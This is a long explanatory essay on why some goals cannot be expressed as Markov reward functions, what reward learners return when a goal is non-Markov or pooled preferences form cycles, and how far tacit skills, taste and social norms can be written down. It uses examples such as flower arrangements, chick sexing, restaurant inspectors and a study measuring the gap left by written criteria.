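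A designer could also reward one acceptable policy instead of conveying the whole task. This always works for a policy that takes a fixed action in each state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. The hosts could give the robot a reward of 1 for roses in the dining room and 1 for lilies in the hall. The robot would do what they want until the day the florist has no lilies fit for the hall. It would then get 1 for putting roses in both rooms but 0 for putting lilies in the dining room and roses in the hall, so it would choose matching flowers.

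Another example from Abel and colleagues is less convincing. They consider an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If its moves never fail, a reward of 1 for every step that continues straight out from the start produces this behaviour. The task counts as impossible only because a policy also specifies what the agent would do in squares it never reaches, and no reward can penalise its choices there. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) call such conclusions unsatisfying in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The difficulty becomes real if the agent sometimes slips sideways, because it can then land in squares where "always up" and "always right" must both be optimal, which makes a mixture of the two optimal as well.

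### A test for any finite task

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. A policy's expected total reward is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits counting for less, and adding up the results. These frequencies don't depend on the reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard software can solve a list of such inequalities or show that they conflict. If the rewards can be any numbers, the time required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If they must come from a fixed list such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

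It is enough to compare a set of acceptable policies with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single action. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one action at a time until it is optimal, and it must become one of these neighbours along the way. So if the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours, they also beat every other unacceptable policy.

A failed test can be useful to the designer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the procedure to detect when the agent's representation of the state is inadequate for the task. In the flower example, a failed test would show the hosts that the robot needs to remember the dining room.

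But the procedure needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. An agent with ten states and three actions has 59,049 policies, and a robot in a real kitchen has far more.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward function could express. Reward functions could express more of the sets under the looser standard, and fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. The researchers take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't just contrived exceptions. It is weak evidence about ordinary goals, though, because people don't choose acceptable behaviour at random.

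They also trained an agent with a reward that the procedure had designed. The agent had to cross a small grid containing a fire, and its moves went sideways 35 percent of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire produced slightly different behaviour, as expected, because it doesn't require as much caution.

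### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They define a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and ask what conditions a preference must meet for some Markov reward to represent it. Four of the conditions are axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they add a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*.

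| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If chicken beats fish and fish beats pasta, chicken beats pasta | Preferring pasta to chicken all the same |
| Independence | If an apple beats a banana, a coin toss for an apple or chocolate beats a coin toss for a banana or chocolate | Valuing certainty for its own sake |
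| Continuity | If a tasty dinner beats a plain one and a plain one beats a poisoned one, some gamble between tasty and poisoned is exactly as good as plain | Refusing any risk of poison, however small, for better taste |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting different flowers in the two rooms |

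If *u* is the value of a history, *t* a single step and *A* and *B* two futures, the fifth axiom amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

where *t · A* means the step followed by the future. Suppose roast chicken is worth 10 points more than soup, and γ is 0.9 for an hour's wait. After the wait, the chicken must be worth 9 points more. If γ is 1, a guest who faces a coin toss between chicken and soup shouldn't care which of the two would arrive an hour late.

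The factor can shrink or erase a difference, but it can't reverse it. The hosts' wish about flowers requires a reversal, because lilies in the hall are better than roses if the dining room has roses and worse if it has lilies. Yet this wish satisfies the other four axioms, and a value of 1 for different flowers and 0 for matching ones represents it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. They also point out that the first four are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. But the agent, or whoever rewards it, may have to remember everything that has happened.

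### Is breaking an axiom a mistake?

Whether it is reasonable to break an axiom depends on the axiom, and breaking temporal γ-indifference is often reasonable. People who want a varied menu or a promise kept care about how an act relates to earlier events. They can keep these goals if the state includes those events.

Completeness is also open to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They don't reject reward functions, but they urge researchers to notice what is lost by using one and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks even outcomes that the person never compared. That may be acceptable when a robot has to choose soon, but its choice then reflects the designer's numbers rather than the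 person's values.

The standard challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Removing an 89 percent chance of one million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under independence the preference shouldn't change. Some theorists regard the change as an error, while others think it is reasonable to accept a lower expected payout in exchange for certainty. Bowling and colleagues find the intuition behind independence fairly powerful, but acknowledge that it met with scepticism from the start.

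A host who says that no improvement in taste could justify any risk of poisoning violates the continuity axiom. If he also drives across town for better ingredients, he accepts a small risk of death for better taste, so he probably doesn't hold the absolute view he states. People who believe in strict prohibitions could reply that risking an accident differs from serving poison. If they are right, their goal is coherent and no reward function can represent it.

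Transitivity is the hardest axiom to give up. Someone who prefers chicken to fish, fish to pasta and pasta to chicken will always prefer another dish to the one the robot serves. But a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose one guest ranks chicken first, fish second and pasta third, another ranks fish first, pasta second and chicken third, and another ranks pasta first, chicken second and fish third. Two of the three guests then prefer chicken to fish, two prefer fish to pasta, and two prefer pasta to chicken.

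### Several aims, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three familiar classes of goals. They count a goal as expressed only if the reward function ranks all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others also matters.

The first family consists of tasks with several aims. Suppose the hosts have two children with opposite tastes and care only about the less satisfied one. A robot that always cooks for Anna gives her an average satisfaction of 10 and Ben 0, and a robot that always cooks for Ben does the reverse. A robot that tosses a coin each night gives both children 5, and the hosts like this best. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the children's satisfaction, the coin-tossing robot earns the average of what the other two earn, whatever the weights, so it can't score higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward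 can combine several rewards only by a weighted sum. Their result also rules out strict priorities, such as safety first with taste as a tie-breaker, and the constrained problems of the last section.

Caution about risk can also be hard to express as a reward. A cautious person may prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single choice, the designer can set the reward to the square root of the points, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. But suppose the agent collects points over many steps and the person values the square root of the final total. An agent that already has 100 points should take the gamble, which is worth 10.27 on average compared with 10.25 for the safe option. The right choice depends on the running total, and a Markov reward can't depend on that unless the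 state includes it.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way have totals that differ only by rescaling and shifting. This rules out the usual formulas for caution. They acknowledge that a cautious reward can exist in particular environments where many trajectories can't occur. The designer would need to know the environment in detail to find that reward, and it might not work in other environments.

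The last family concerns what an agent *could* do, and Skalse and Abate call these tasks *modal*. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. The agent need never go back, so a record of where it went doesn't show whether it obeyed. Hosts might likewise want the robot always to have a clear path to the back door. If they know the kitchen well, they can list the furniture positions that would block the path and penalise each one, but the list would be wrong for a kitchen with a different layout. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the task's dependence on what is possible is trivial.

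These proofs don't rule out learning the tasks. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk aversion and some modal tasks. Each algorithm uses something other than the plain sum of a Markov reward.

### Choosing a more expressive language

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer might switch to a formal language that can express everything. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can.

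None of the languages in practical use was more expressive than all the others. Temporal logic marks each trajectory only as true or false, so it can't put three policies in strict order when both the policies and the environment are deterministic. Rewards averaged over an endless future ignore anything that happens only at the beginning. Reward machines, with their usual discounting, always give nearly identical policies nearly identical values, so they can't fully express "never break a vase" for a robot that works forever. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase each day will almost certainly break one eventually, so its value should drop to that of a clumsy robot, and temporal logic can express that drop.

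Some goals set a threshold on probability. The hosts might want at least a 50% chance that dinner is on time, and not care about any improvement beyond that. A function applied to the expected total reward can express this, but scoring each trajectory and averaging the scores can't, because a higher chance of a well-scored trajectory always raises the average.

The most expressive language in the comparison is a direct ranking of all policies, which can express any ranking by definition but has to be written out in full. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the languages at the top of their hierarchy is practical to optimise in general, though they didn't study this. Some of their results also depend on definitions that allow unrealistic freedom. For example, one language can express as much as an arbitrary score for every trajectory, because it gives each trajectory a unique total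 and then converts that total into any score the designer likes. Nobody could write such a conversion by hand for a real task. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, so some results would change for agents with memory.

### What a reward learner will return

These limits also apply to agents that learn their rewards from people. Subramani and colleagues point out that reward models have often taken a single transition as input and returned a number, which assumes that the goal is Markov. This assumption has worked well for some tasks, such as training a simulated agent to do backflips. When it is false, the learner must still return a Markov reward, and any Markov reward it returns will be wrong.

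More data doesn't help. Suppose the hosts compare each acceptable flower arrangement with each unacceptable one, equally often and without mistakes. The learner uses the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the more its reward exceeds the alternative's. In the two-room example, the four differences in reward always add to zero. The best fit therefore sets them all to zero, so the learner concludes that the hosts don't care about the flowers, however many comparisons it sees.

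If the comparisons mostly involve roses in the dining room and lilies in the hall, the learner may rank that arrangement first. But the totals must balance, so if one acceptable arrangement scores higher than both matching ones, the other must score lower than both. The learned reward would produce good behaviour in ordinary conditions but the wrong choice when the florist runs out of lilies. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose in general by approximating such goals with Markov rewards.

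A designer can avoid this failure by letting the reward model see the whole trajectory. Reward models for language models already score complete answers, but they face a different obstacle, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Developers usually pool many people's judgments, and pooled preferences can form a cycle like those of the three dinner guests.

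Suppose people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with a probability of two thirds. To match these probabilities, the reward would have to fall by log 2, or about 0.69, from the first answer to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. The first answer's reward would then have to be about 2.08 lower than itself, which is impossible. The reward function that fits best gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

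Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from features of the answers that the model fails to distinguish, and the second from disagreements that no single scale can represent. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates answers whose comparisons form cycles. In tests on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward can always ignore extra detail, so the detail isn't harmful in principle, and the training method or the amount of data may have contributed to this result.

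### Easy to say in English

Every task that these proofs show to be inexpressible can be stated in a sentence. A child would understand "put different flowers in the two rooms" or "always leave yourself a way back". Another person could apply either instruction, and could check from a photograph of both rooms whether the robot had followed the one about flowers. The tasks can be described, and some can also be recognised, but their value can't be calculated by adding up separate rewards for their parts.

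The theorems therefore provide no evidence about whether reward functions can express tacit goals. A Markov reward for good dough may well exist, but the procedure of Abel and colleagues wouldn't help the baker find it, because the procedure starts from a task that somebody has already specified. If she pressed fifty lumps and ranked them from best to worst, it would return fifty numbers in the right order but give her no way to score a new lump.

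## Which skills can people exercise but not explain?

A baker who can rank fifty lumps of dough knows something about dough, even if she can't say what it is. She may be following a rule that nobody has put into words yet, or there may be no rule that words could convey. In the first case, the hosts should study her more closely and write the rule down for their robot. In the second, they should stop asking for explanations and look for another signal.

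### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this problem its modern form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), where he attacked the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a truth about how to act and then applying it. He imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player learns to recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim applies or can't see how to apply it.

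Telling the bad player more doesn't help. If the good player adds advice about when to use each maxim, applying that advice also takes intelligence, so the bad player needs advice about how to apply it, and so on without end. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody has any money. He concludes that knowing *how* to do something can't be reduced to knowing *that* certain things are true.

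The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the two premises this regress needs. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it. The second is that nobody can use a piece of knowledge without first contemplating it. Contemplating is itself something people do, so the first premise applies again and the chain never ends. Critics reject both premises. They argue that the first holds only for intentional acts, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. Contemplating a fact need not be intentional, so the premise need not apply to it. Against the second, they point out that people leaving a room turn the doorknob without thinking that turning it opens the door.

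Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she knows this in a practical manner. They need the last condition because someone can know such a fact only by observation and still lack the skill. A beginner who watches a swimmer and believes her instructor's true statement, "that is a way you could swim", may still be unable to swim.

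Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this condition doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the word "practical" just reintroduces know-how under another name. One defender, Carlotta Pavese, compares practical knowledge to a computer program. On her account, representing a task practically means breaking it down into steps that one can already carry out.

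The dispute matters less for training a robot than it first appears, because both sides accept that a learner can hear and believe everything an expert says and still be unable to perform. Neither side has to deny that the skill has rules that can be stated, and Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. The chess maxims may be excellent, but the bad player lacks the ability to use them, and a machine can sometimes acquire that ability by trial and error.

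### More than people can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about skills whose rules the skilled person doesn't know. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist can ride well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Elsewhere he worked out that she must steer toward the side on which she is falling, in a curve that is four times as wide if she is going twice as fast. Few cyclists could state this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

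Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses if he looks at the bat instead. People recognise a face by relying on its features without being able to list them. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a man suspected of being his accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

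Polanyi claims that people can know how to do things before anybody has found out how they do them. This allows for later discovery, and he agrees that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He also makes a stronger claim, that teaching always leaves a gap because the pupil has to discover for himself how to coordinate the parts. But this gap is in the instructions for *performing* a skill. A robot that receives a reliable reward for staying upright can learn the coordination by practising.

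Psychologists have since found that people often don't notice how little they know about their own judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The experiment shows that a sincere explanation can miss the actual cause of a choice. It doesn't show that a baker is wrong about dough, since people choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report.

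Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate five strawberry jams and compared the ratings with a ranking by trained tasters. The average correlation was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams, but 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked them. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the students thought of reasons that were easy to put into words and then changed their ratings to match. Using words isn't always harmful, since the trained tasters had scored the jams on a list of sensory qualities. But the hosts would be wise to record the baker's verdict on each lump before they ask her to explain it.

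Teachers leave out a lot too. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching how to open an emergency airway through the neck. On average, the surgeons omitted 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions on a checklist drawn from detailed interviews with surgeons. When the three were interviewed themselves, they described 44 percent of all the steps without prompting and 66 percent with it, so prompting recovered a good part of what was missing. The study can't measure how much surgeons would leave out under any questioning, because the checklist contained only things that some surgeon had stated.

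### Three reasons for silence

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it is not explained. It is *relational* if people could describe it but nobody has made the effort. It is *somatic* if it belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. It is *collective* if it belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding between road users that lets a cyclist ride in traffic. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes a passage that calls only the collective kind a real mystery, because individuals only borrow it from the group and it changes as the group does.

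All three occur in a kitchen. The hosts may never have told anyone that the good knives don't go in the dishwasher. The baker knows by feel how hard to press. How long to leave guests alone with their coffee depends on what people in that place and time consider polite.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a working design for a new type of gas laser. He found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Some of what they needed was simple. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without knowing that it mattered. In Collins's later terms, much of this was relational, since a sentence about the lead could have replaced a visit. Interviews at a small number of laboratories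 can't show how much the visits themselves contributed.

Software projects have unwritten rules of the same kind. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent tasks from real projects, and its code passed all the tests on 19.1 percent of them. Giving it the source code of every function it needed raised that rate by only a fifth. One project wraps each user's question in a standard template before searching its stored documents, so the program must also wrap each document in that template before storing it, but no file states this rule. The agent left the template out and missed a second unwritten rule. Its code ran without an error but failed every test, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed a gap.

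Jiang and colleagues therefore made the agent practise. They deleted the body of an existing function, had the agent write it again, and ran both versions on the same inputs. Where the results differed, the agent could revise its version up to three times. It then wrote down what it had missed and when the lesson applied, and the system showed it these notes whenever it later opened related code. With the notes, the agent's success rate rose to 32.1 percent. The gain depended heavily on the underlying model. GPT-5.5 went from 16.0 to 42.8 percent, but Qwen3.6-Plus went only from 26.0 to 27.5.

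This is relational knowledge, because it ended up as text that another agent could use. Two engineers sorted 75 of the notes and found that the largest group, about a third, were rules specific to the project's purpose. Most of the rest concerned how to call other parts of the code, what those parts expect, and how to handle errors. When the agent wrote its notes from the source code without practising, it still succeeded on 27.5 percent of tasks, achieving about two-thirds of the improvement, so the paper's claim that reading the code can't recover such knowledge is too strong.

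Practice worked here because the original function gave the correct result for every input. The baker can't give a robot anything like that function. She can only press the dough and say whether it is right.

### What the chick sexers couldn't say

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females on the first day, because males eat but don't lay eggs. Professional sexers do this at about 1,000 chicks an hour, with more than 98 percent accuracy, by looking for half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Philosophers like this example because the sexers often report that they don't know how they decide. In *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), one sexer recalls a chick on which "there was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

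Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that a large part of chick sexing can be explained on one sheet of paper. Biederman had looked at photographs of the chicks' genital bumps on and off for almost twenty years without seeing any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was round in males and pointed or flat in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

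They tested the rule on students and academics who had never sexed a chick. Everyone sorted 18 photographs, and then about half the group spent a minute reading instructions on where to look. The instructions compared the male bump to a watermelon and the pointed female one to an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a new order. Five professional chick sexers also sorted them.

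| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The novices also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. That is higher than the correlation of 0.57 between two random halves of the professionals.

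The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the photographs had originally been chosen to show rare and difficult types. The scores rise to 89.8 percent for the instructed novices and 84.1 percent for the professionals when weighted by how common each type is. Professionals do far better at work, where they can gently squeeze a live chick and watch the bump change shape. The instructions didn't teach anyone how to hold a chick, and a single rule doesn't cover the rare types, which sexers said took them years to learn.

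Those last few percentage points are worth a lot of money. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. A novice with 89.8 percent accuracy would owe the hatchery about $27 for every thousand chicks, while a professional with 99.4 percent accuracy would earn nearly $8.

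Even so, this is strong evidence that an expert's failure to explain a skill doesn't mean it can't be explained. Carlson used a difference that he had never had to describe, and two outsiders put it into words after watching him work. Horsey argues that this is normal, and that judgments which seem to take in a whole object at once usually rest on particular features. For example, skilled readers feel that they recognise words at a glance, but when asked whether a word names a flower, they often accept "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they convert letters into sounds without noticing. In 1940, Britain needed people who could tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. The enthusiasts who could do it didn't know how to teach it, so the training centres developed their methods partly by trial and error. Today's trainees learn which features to look for.

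Chick sexing is a favourable case for written instructions because there are only two answers and one visible contrast separates most examples. It doesn't show that every skill can be written down this way. Recognising a face or judging a lump of dough may depend on many small cues, and how much each cue matters may depend on the others. A complete description might then exist but be too long for anyone to use.

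Chick sexing was also favourable because every chick has a sex, regardless of how anyone judges its bump. That is why Biederman and Shiffrar could say that the instructed novices beat the professionals on these photographs. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its organs.

### Tacit skills and tacit standards

In most of the famous examples of tacit knowledge, the skill is hard to explain, but it is easy to tell whether someone has exercised it successfully.

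| Task | Can the skilled person say how? | What settles whether it worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle | Hardly at all | The bicycle stays up |
| Building a laser | Partly | The laser produces a beam |
| Sexing a chick | Often not | The chick's organs |
| Making dough that feels right | Partly | The baker's touch |

The first three tasks are well suited to reward learning because people can state the goal even though they can't explain the skill. A robot could earn one point for every second that its bicycle leans less than 20 degrees, and nobody would need to explain balance to it. Similarly, the robot hand learned to spin a pen under a reward written by Eureka, and no one had to describe what each finger should do. Training may still be slow or unsafe, and a person's demonstrations may speed it up.

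Dough is harder because the standard is tacit as well. But if the baker cares about the feel of the dough only because it predicts a good loaf, the loaf is the real standard and the feel is a cue, like the bump on a chick. The hosts can then bake every lump, measure how high it rises, and let the robot learn which doughs rise well. The robot might even learn to predict loaves better than the baker does. This works only as far as people can measure what makes a loaf good. If that depends entirely on how the bread tastes to the baker, the standard is still tacit, but it applies to the bread instead of the dough.

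If her touch is the final standard, no outside fact can show that a proposed rule is right where it disagrees with her. The hosts can still look for a rule, as Biederman and Shiffrar did. They could measure how far each lump of dough springs back and how much it sticks, and check whether these measurements predict her verdicts.

They can check whether she agrees with herself by dividing lumps in half and handing her the two halves at different times, without telling her that they came from the same lump. Suppose she gives both halves the same verdict 82 percent of the time. If she has a settled opinion about each lump and her slips are independent, each verdict matches that opinion 90 percent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A robot that had learned her standard perfectly would still disagree with one in ten of her verdicts, and training it to remove that disagreement would only teach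 it her slips. If she agreed with herself no more often than chance, her verdicts would contain no stable standard for the robot to learn.

A baker whose verdicts are consistent can use them to teach the robot what she can't put into words, provided its sensors can detect what her fingers feel. The table that makes guests feel welcome is harder, because its standard doesn't belong to any one person whom the hosts could test this way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that written criteria miss more of a shared preference when more people take part in the judgment, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

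## How much of taste and social norms can be written down?

A robot could follow every rule in an etiquette book and still set a table that feels stiff and unfriendly. Perhaps the book leaves out some rules, or perhaps, as philosophers have argued about both taste and social norms, no list of rules would be enough. Researchers have also begun to measure how much written criteria can capture.

### No recipe for grace

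Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is tall, pale and curved, but it takes taste to see that it is graceful. People defend the judgment that it is graceful by pointing to features anyone can see, such as the line of its neck. Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no set of such features is ever enough to establish that a vase is graceful.

Many ordinary concepts lack a neat definition, but Sibley's claim about "graceful" is stronger. A signed contract, for instance, is valid unless there was fraud, a threat or some other flaw, so someone who knows there was no flaw can conclude that it is valid. Sibley denied that we can reach even this kind of conclusion about whether something is graceful. A person could learn that a vase has slender curves and nothing angular or clumsy about it, and still have to look before calling it graceful. Sibley (2001) adds in *Aesthetic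 and Non‐Aesthetic* that nobody can confirm such judgments mechanically or by appeal to rules.

He did allow that an object's features can rule out an aesthetic term. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a response to his work, accepts the main claim but argues that talking about these as negative conditions encourages a mistake. Dull objects can't be garish, but it doesn't follow that "not dull" belongs to a set of conditions that would establish garishness.

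A different reply is that nobody can write the recipe, but this doesn't matter much for machines. Two vases that match in every visible detail can't differ in grace, so some function, however complicated, maps shapes and colours to grace. Sibley's argument limits what a person can conclude from a description, so it doesn't rule out a machine learning the function from thousands of vases that people have judged.

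Sibley later gave rules a larger role. According to *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* (2016), one of his later essays assumes rules for using words like "graceful". To use the word correctly, a speaker must be pointing to a quality the object really has and expressing appreciation of it. This rule explains what someone means by calling a vase graceful, but it doesn't help a robot find graceful vases.

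### Why a written norm isn't enough

Many social norms are already written down, which makes them look easier to specify than taste, but someone still has to interpret them. Suppose the hosts tell the robot to clear the plates when everyone has finished. If a guest puts down his fork to tell a long story, the robot has to judge whether he has finished. The hosts can add a rule about how guests leave their cutlery, but that rule will need interpretation too.

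Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Her past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So her past answers don't determine whether 125 or 5 is correct when she is asked for 68 plus 57. Neither do any instructions she gave herself, since the words in them could be interpreted just as strangely.

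On Kripke's reading, 125 is correct because that is the answer her community would give. Philosophers still dispute both this account and whether it was Wittgenstein's. The rule-following problem is about what counts as following a maxim at all, so it differs from that of Ryle's bad chess player, who can't put good maxims to use.

People who work from the same text can apply it very differently, even though real rules rarely allow anything as odd as quaddition. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who worked in the food programme for Seattle and the surrounding King County, tested this on restaurant inspectors (Ho and Elias, 2016, *Government Under Review*). They randomly assigned half of the county's inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks with a random colleague. The paired inspectors took turns conducting inspections and scored violations separately. They disagreed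 nearly 60 percent of the time when looking at identical conditions.

That number depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. Two inspectors who agreed 98 percent of the time on each of 45 separate items would still differ on at least one item in about 60 percent of their visits. Even so, a restaurant's result depended partly on which inspector visited.

According to the full study, *Does Peer Review Work?*, the pairs also discussed their differences. Afterwards, inspectors cited more violations. Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, reports that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the staff became more consistent.

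This fits the idea that people learn to apply a rule from one another. But the county also used the paired visits to find the most confusing violations and train staff on them, and some of that training could presumably have gone into the written code. And greater consistency doesn't show that the inspectors became more accurate, since the reluctant ones may sometimes have been right.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Kusch offer a reason why any written code for some norms will become outdated. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they separate actions that people can perform the same way every time, which machines can copy, from actions whose correct form depends on the social setting, such as writing a genuine love letter. A letter assembled from last year's best love letters isn't genuine, and the group keeps changing what counts as genuine. Similarly, a robot could learn a charming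 toast from recordings, but guests will find it canned once every household's robot gives it.

### Measuring what the criteria miss

These arguments don't show how much is missing in practice. Spangher and colleagues, a group that includes Ho, tried to measure it in a preprint from October 2026. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged for their own reasons, by upvoting a story, accepting a paper, merging a piece of code or giving a joke a prize. The texts come from seven fields and have received 317 million judgments. About 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are mostly totals of votes, likes and follows.

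From this material they built 42 prediction tasks, each of which asks which texts people preferred. The main comparisons use 28 tasks, the ones with a full set of models. Each task compares three predictors:

- The *verifiable* model uses only computer programs that check the text, for example whether a code change passes its tests.
- The *articulated* model adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model scores the text on each criterion, and a trained model learns how to combine the scores.
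- The *full* model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and what people chose. It may also see the criterion scores, if that helps.

The measure of success is the probability that a predictor ranks a random preferred text above a random text that wasn't preferred. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are the scores for upvotes on short stories in a Reddit forum where people write to a shared prompt:

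| Predictor | Score | Above a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.650 | 0.150 |
| The same, after a search for more criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 |

The *articulability gap* is the difference between the full model and the best articulated one, here 0.127. To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues divide it by how far the full model beats a coin toss:

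$$\frac{0.792-0.665}{0.792-0.5}\approx 0.43$$

Written criteria therefore miss about 43 percent of the preference the full model can predict. This figure excludes the distance from 0.792 to 1, which comes from noise, individual taste and anything the full model failed to learn.

### Criteria nobody found and cues nobody wanted

A gap could appear simply because the researchers stopped looking for criteria too soon. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria, and also drew on a collection of 53,413 that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. Then they estimated the value of what they hadn't found, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

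$$\text{value still missing} \approx G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

*G* is how much the latest search round improved the score, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. If the round added 0.006 and 40 percent of its proposals were new, the criteria still to be found would add about 0.004 to the score. The formula assumes that searches tend to find valuable criteria before trivial ones. To check the formula, the researchers cut off seven searches at 30 earlier points, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate.

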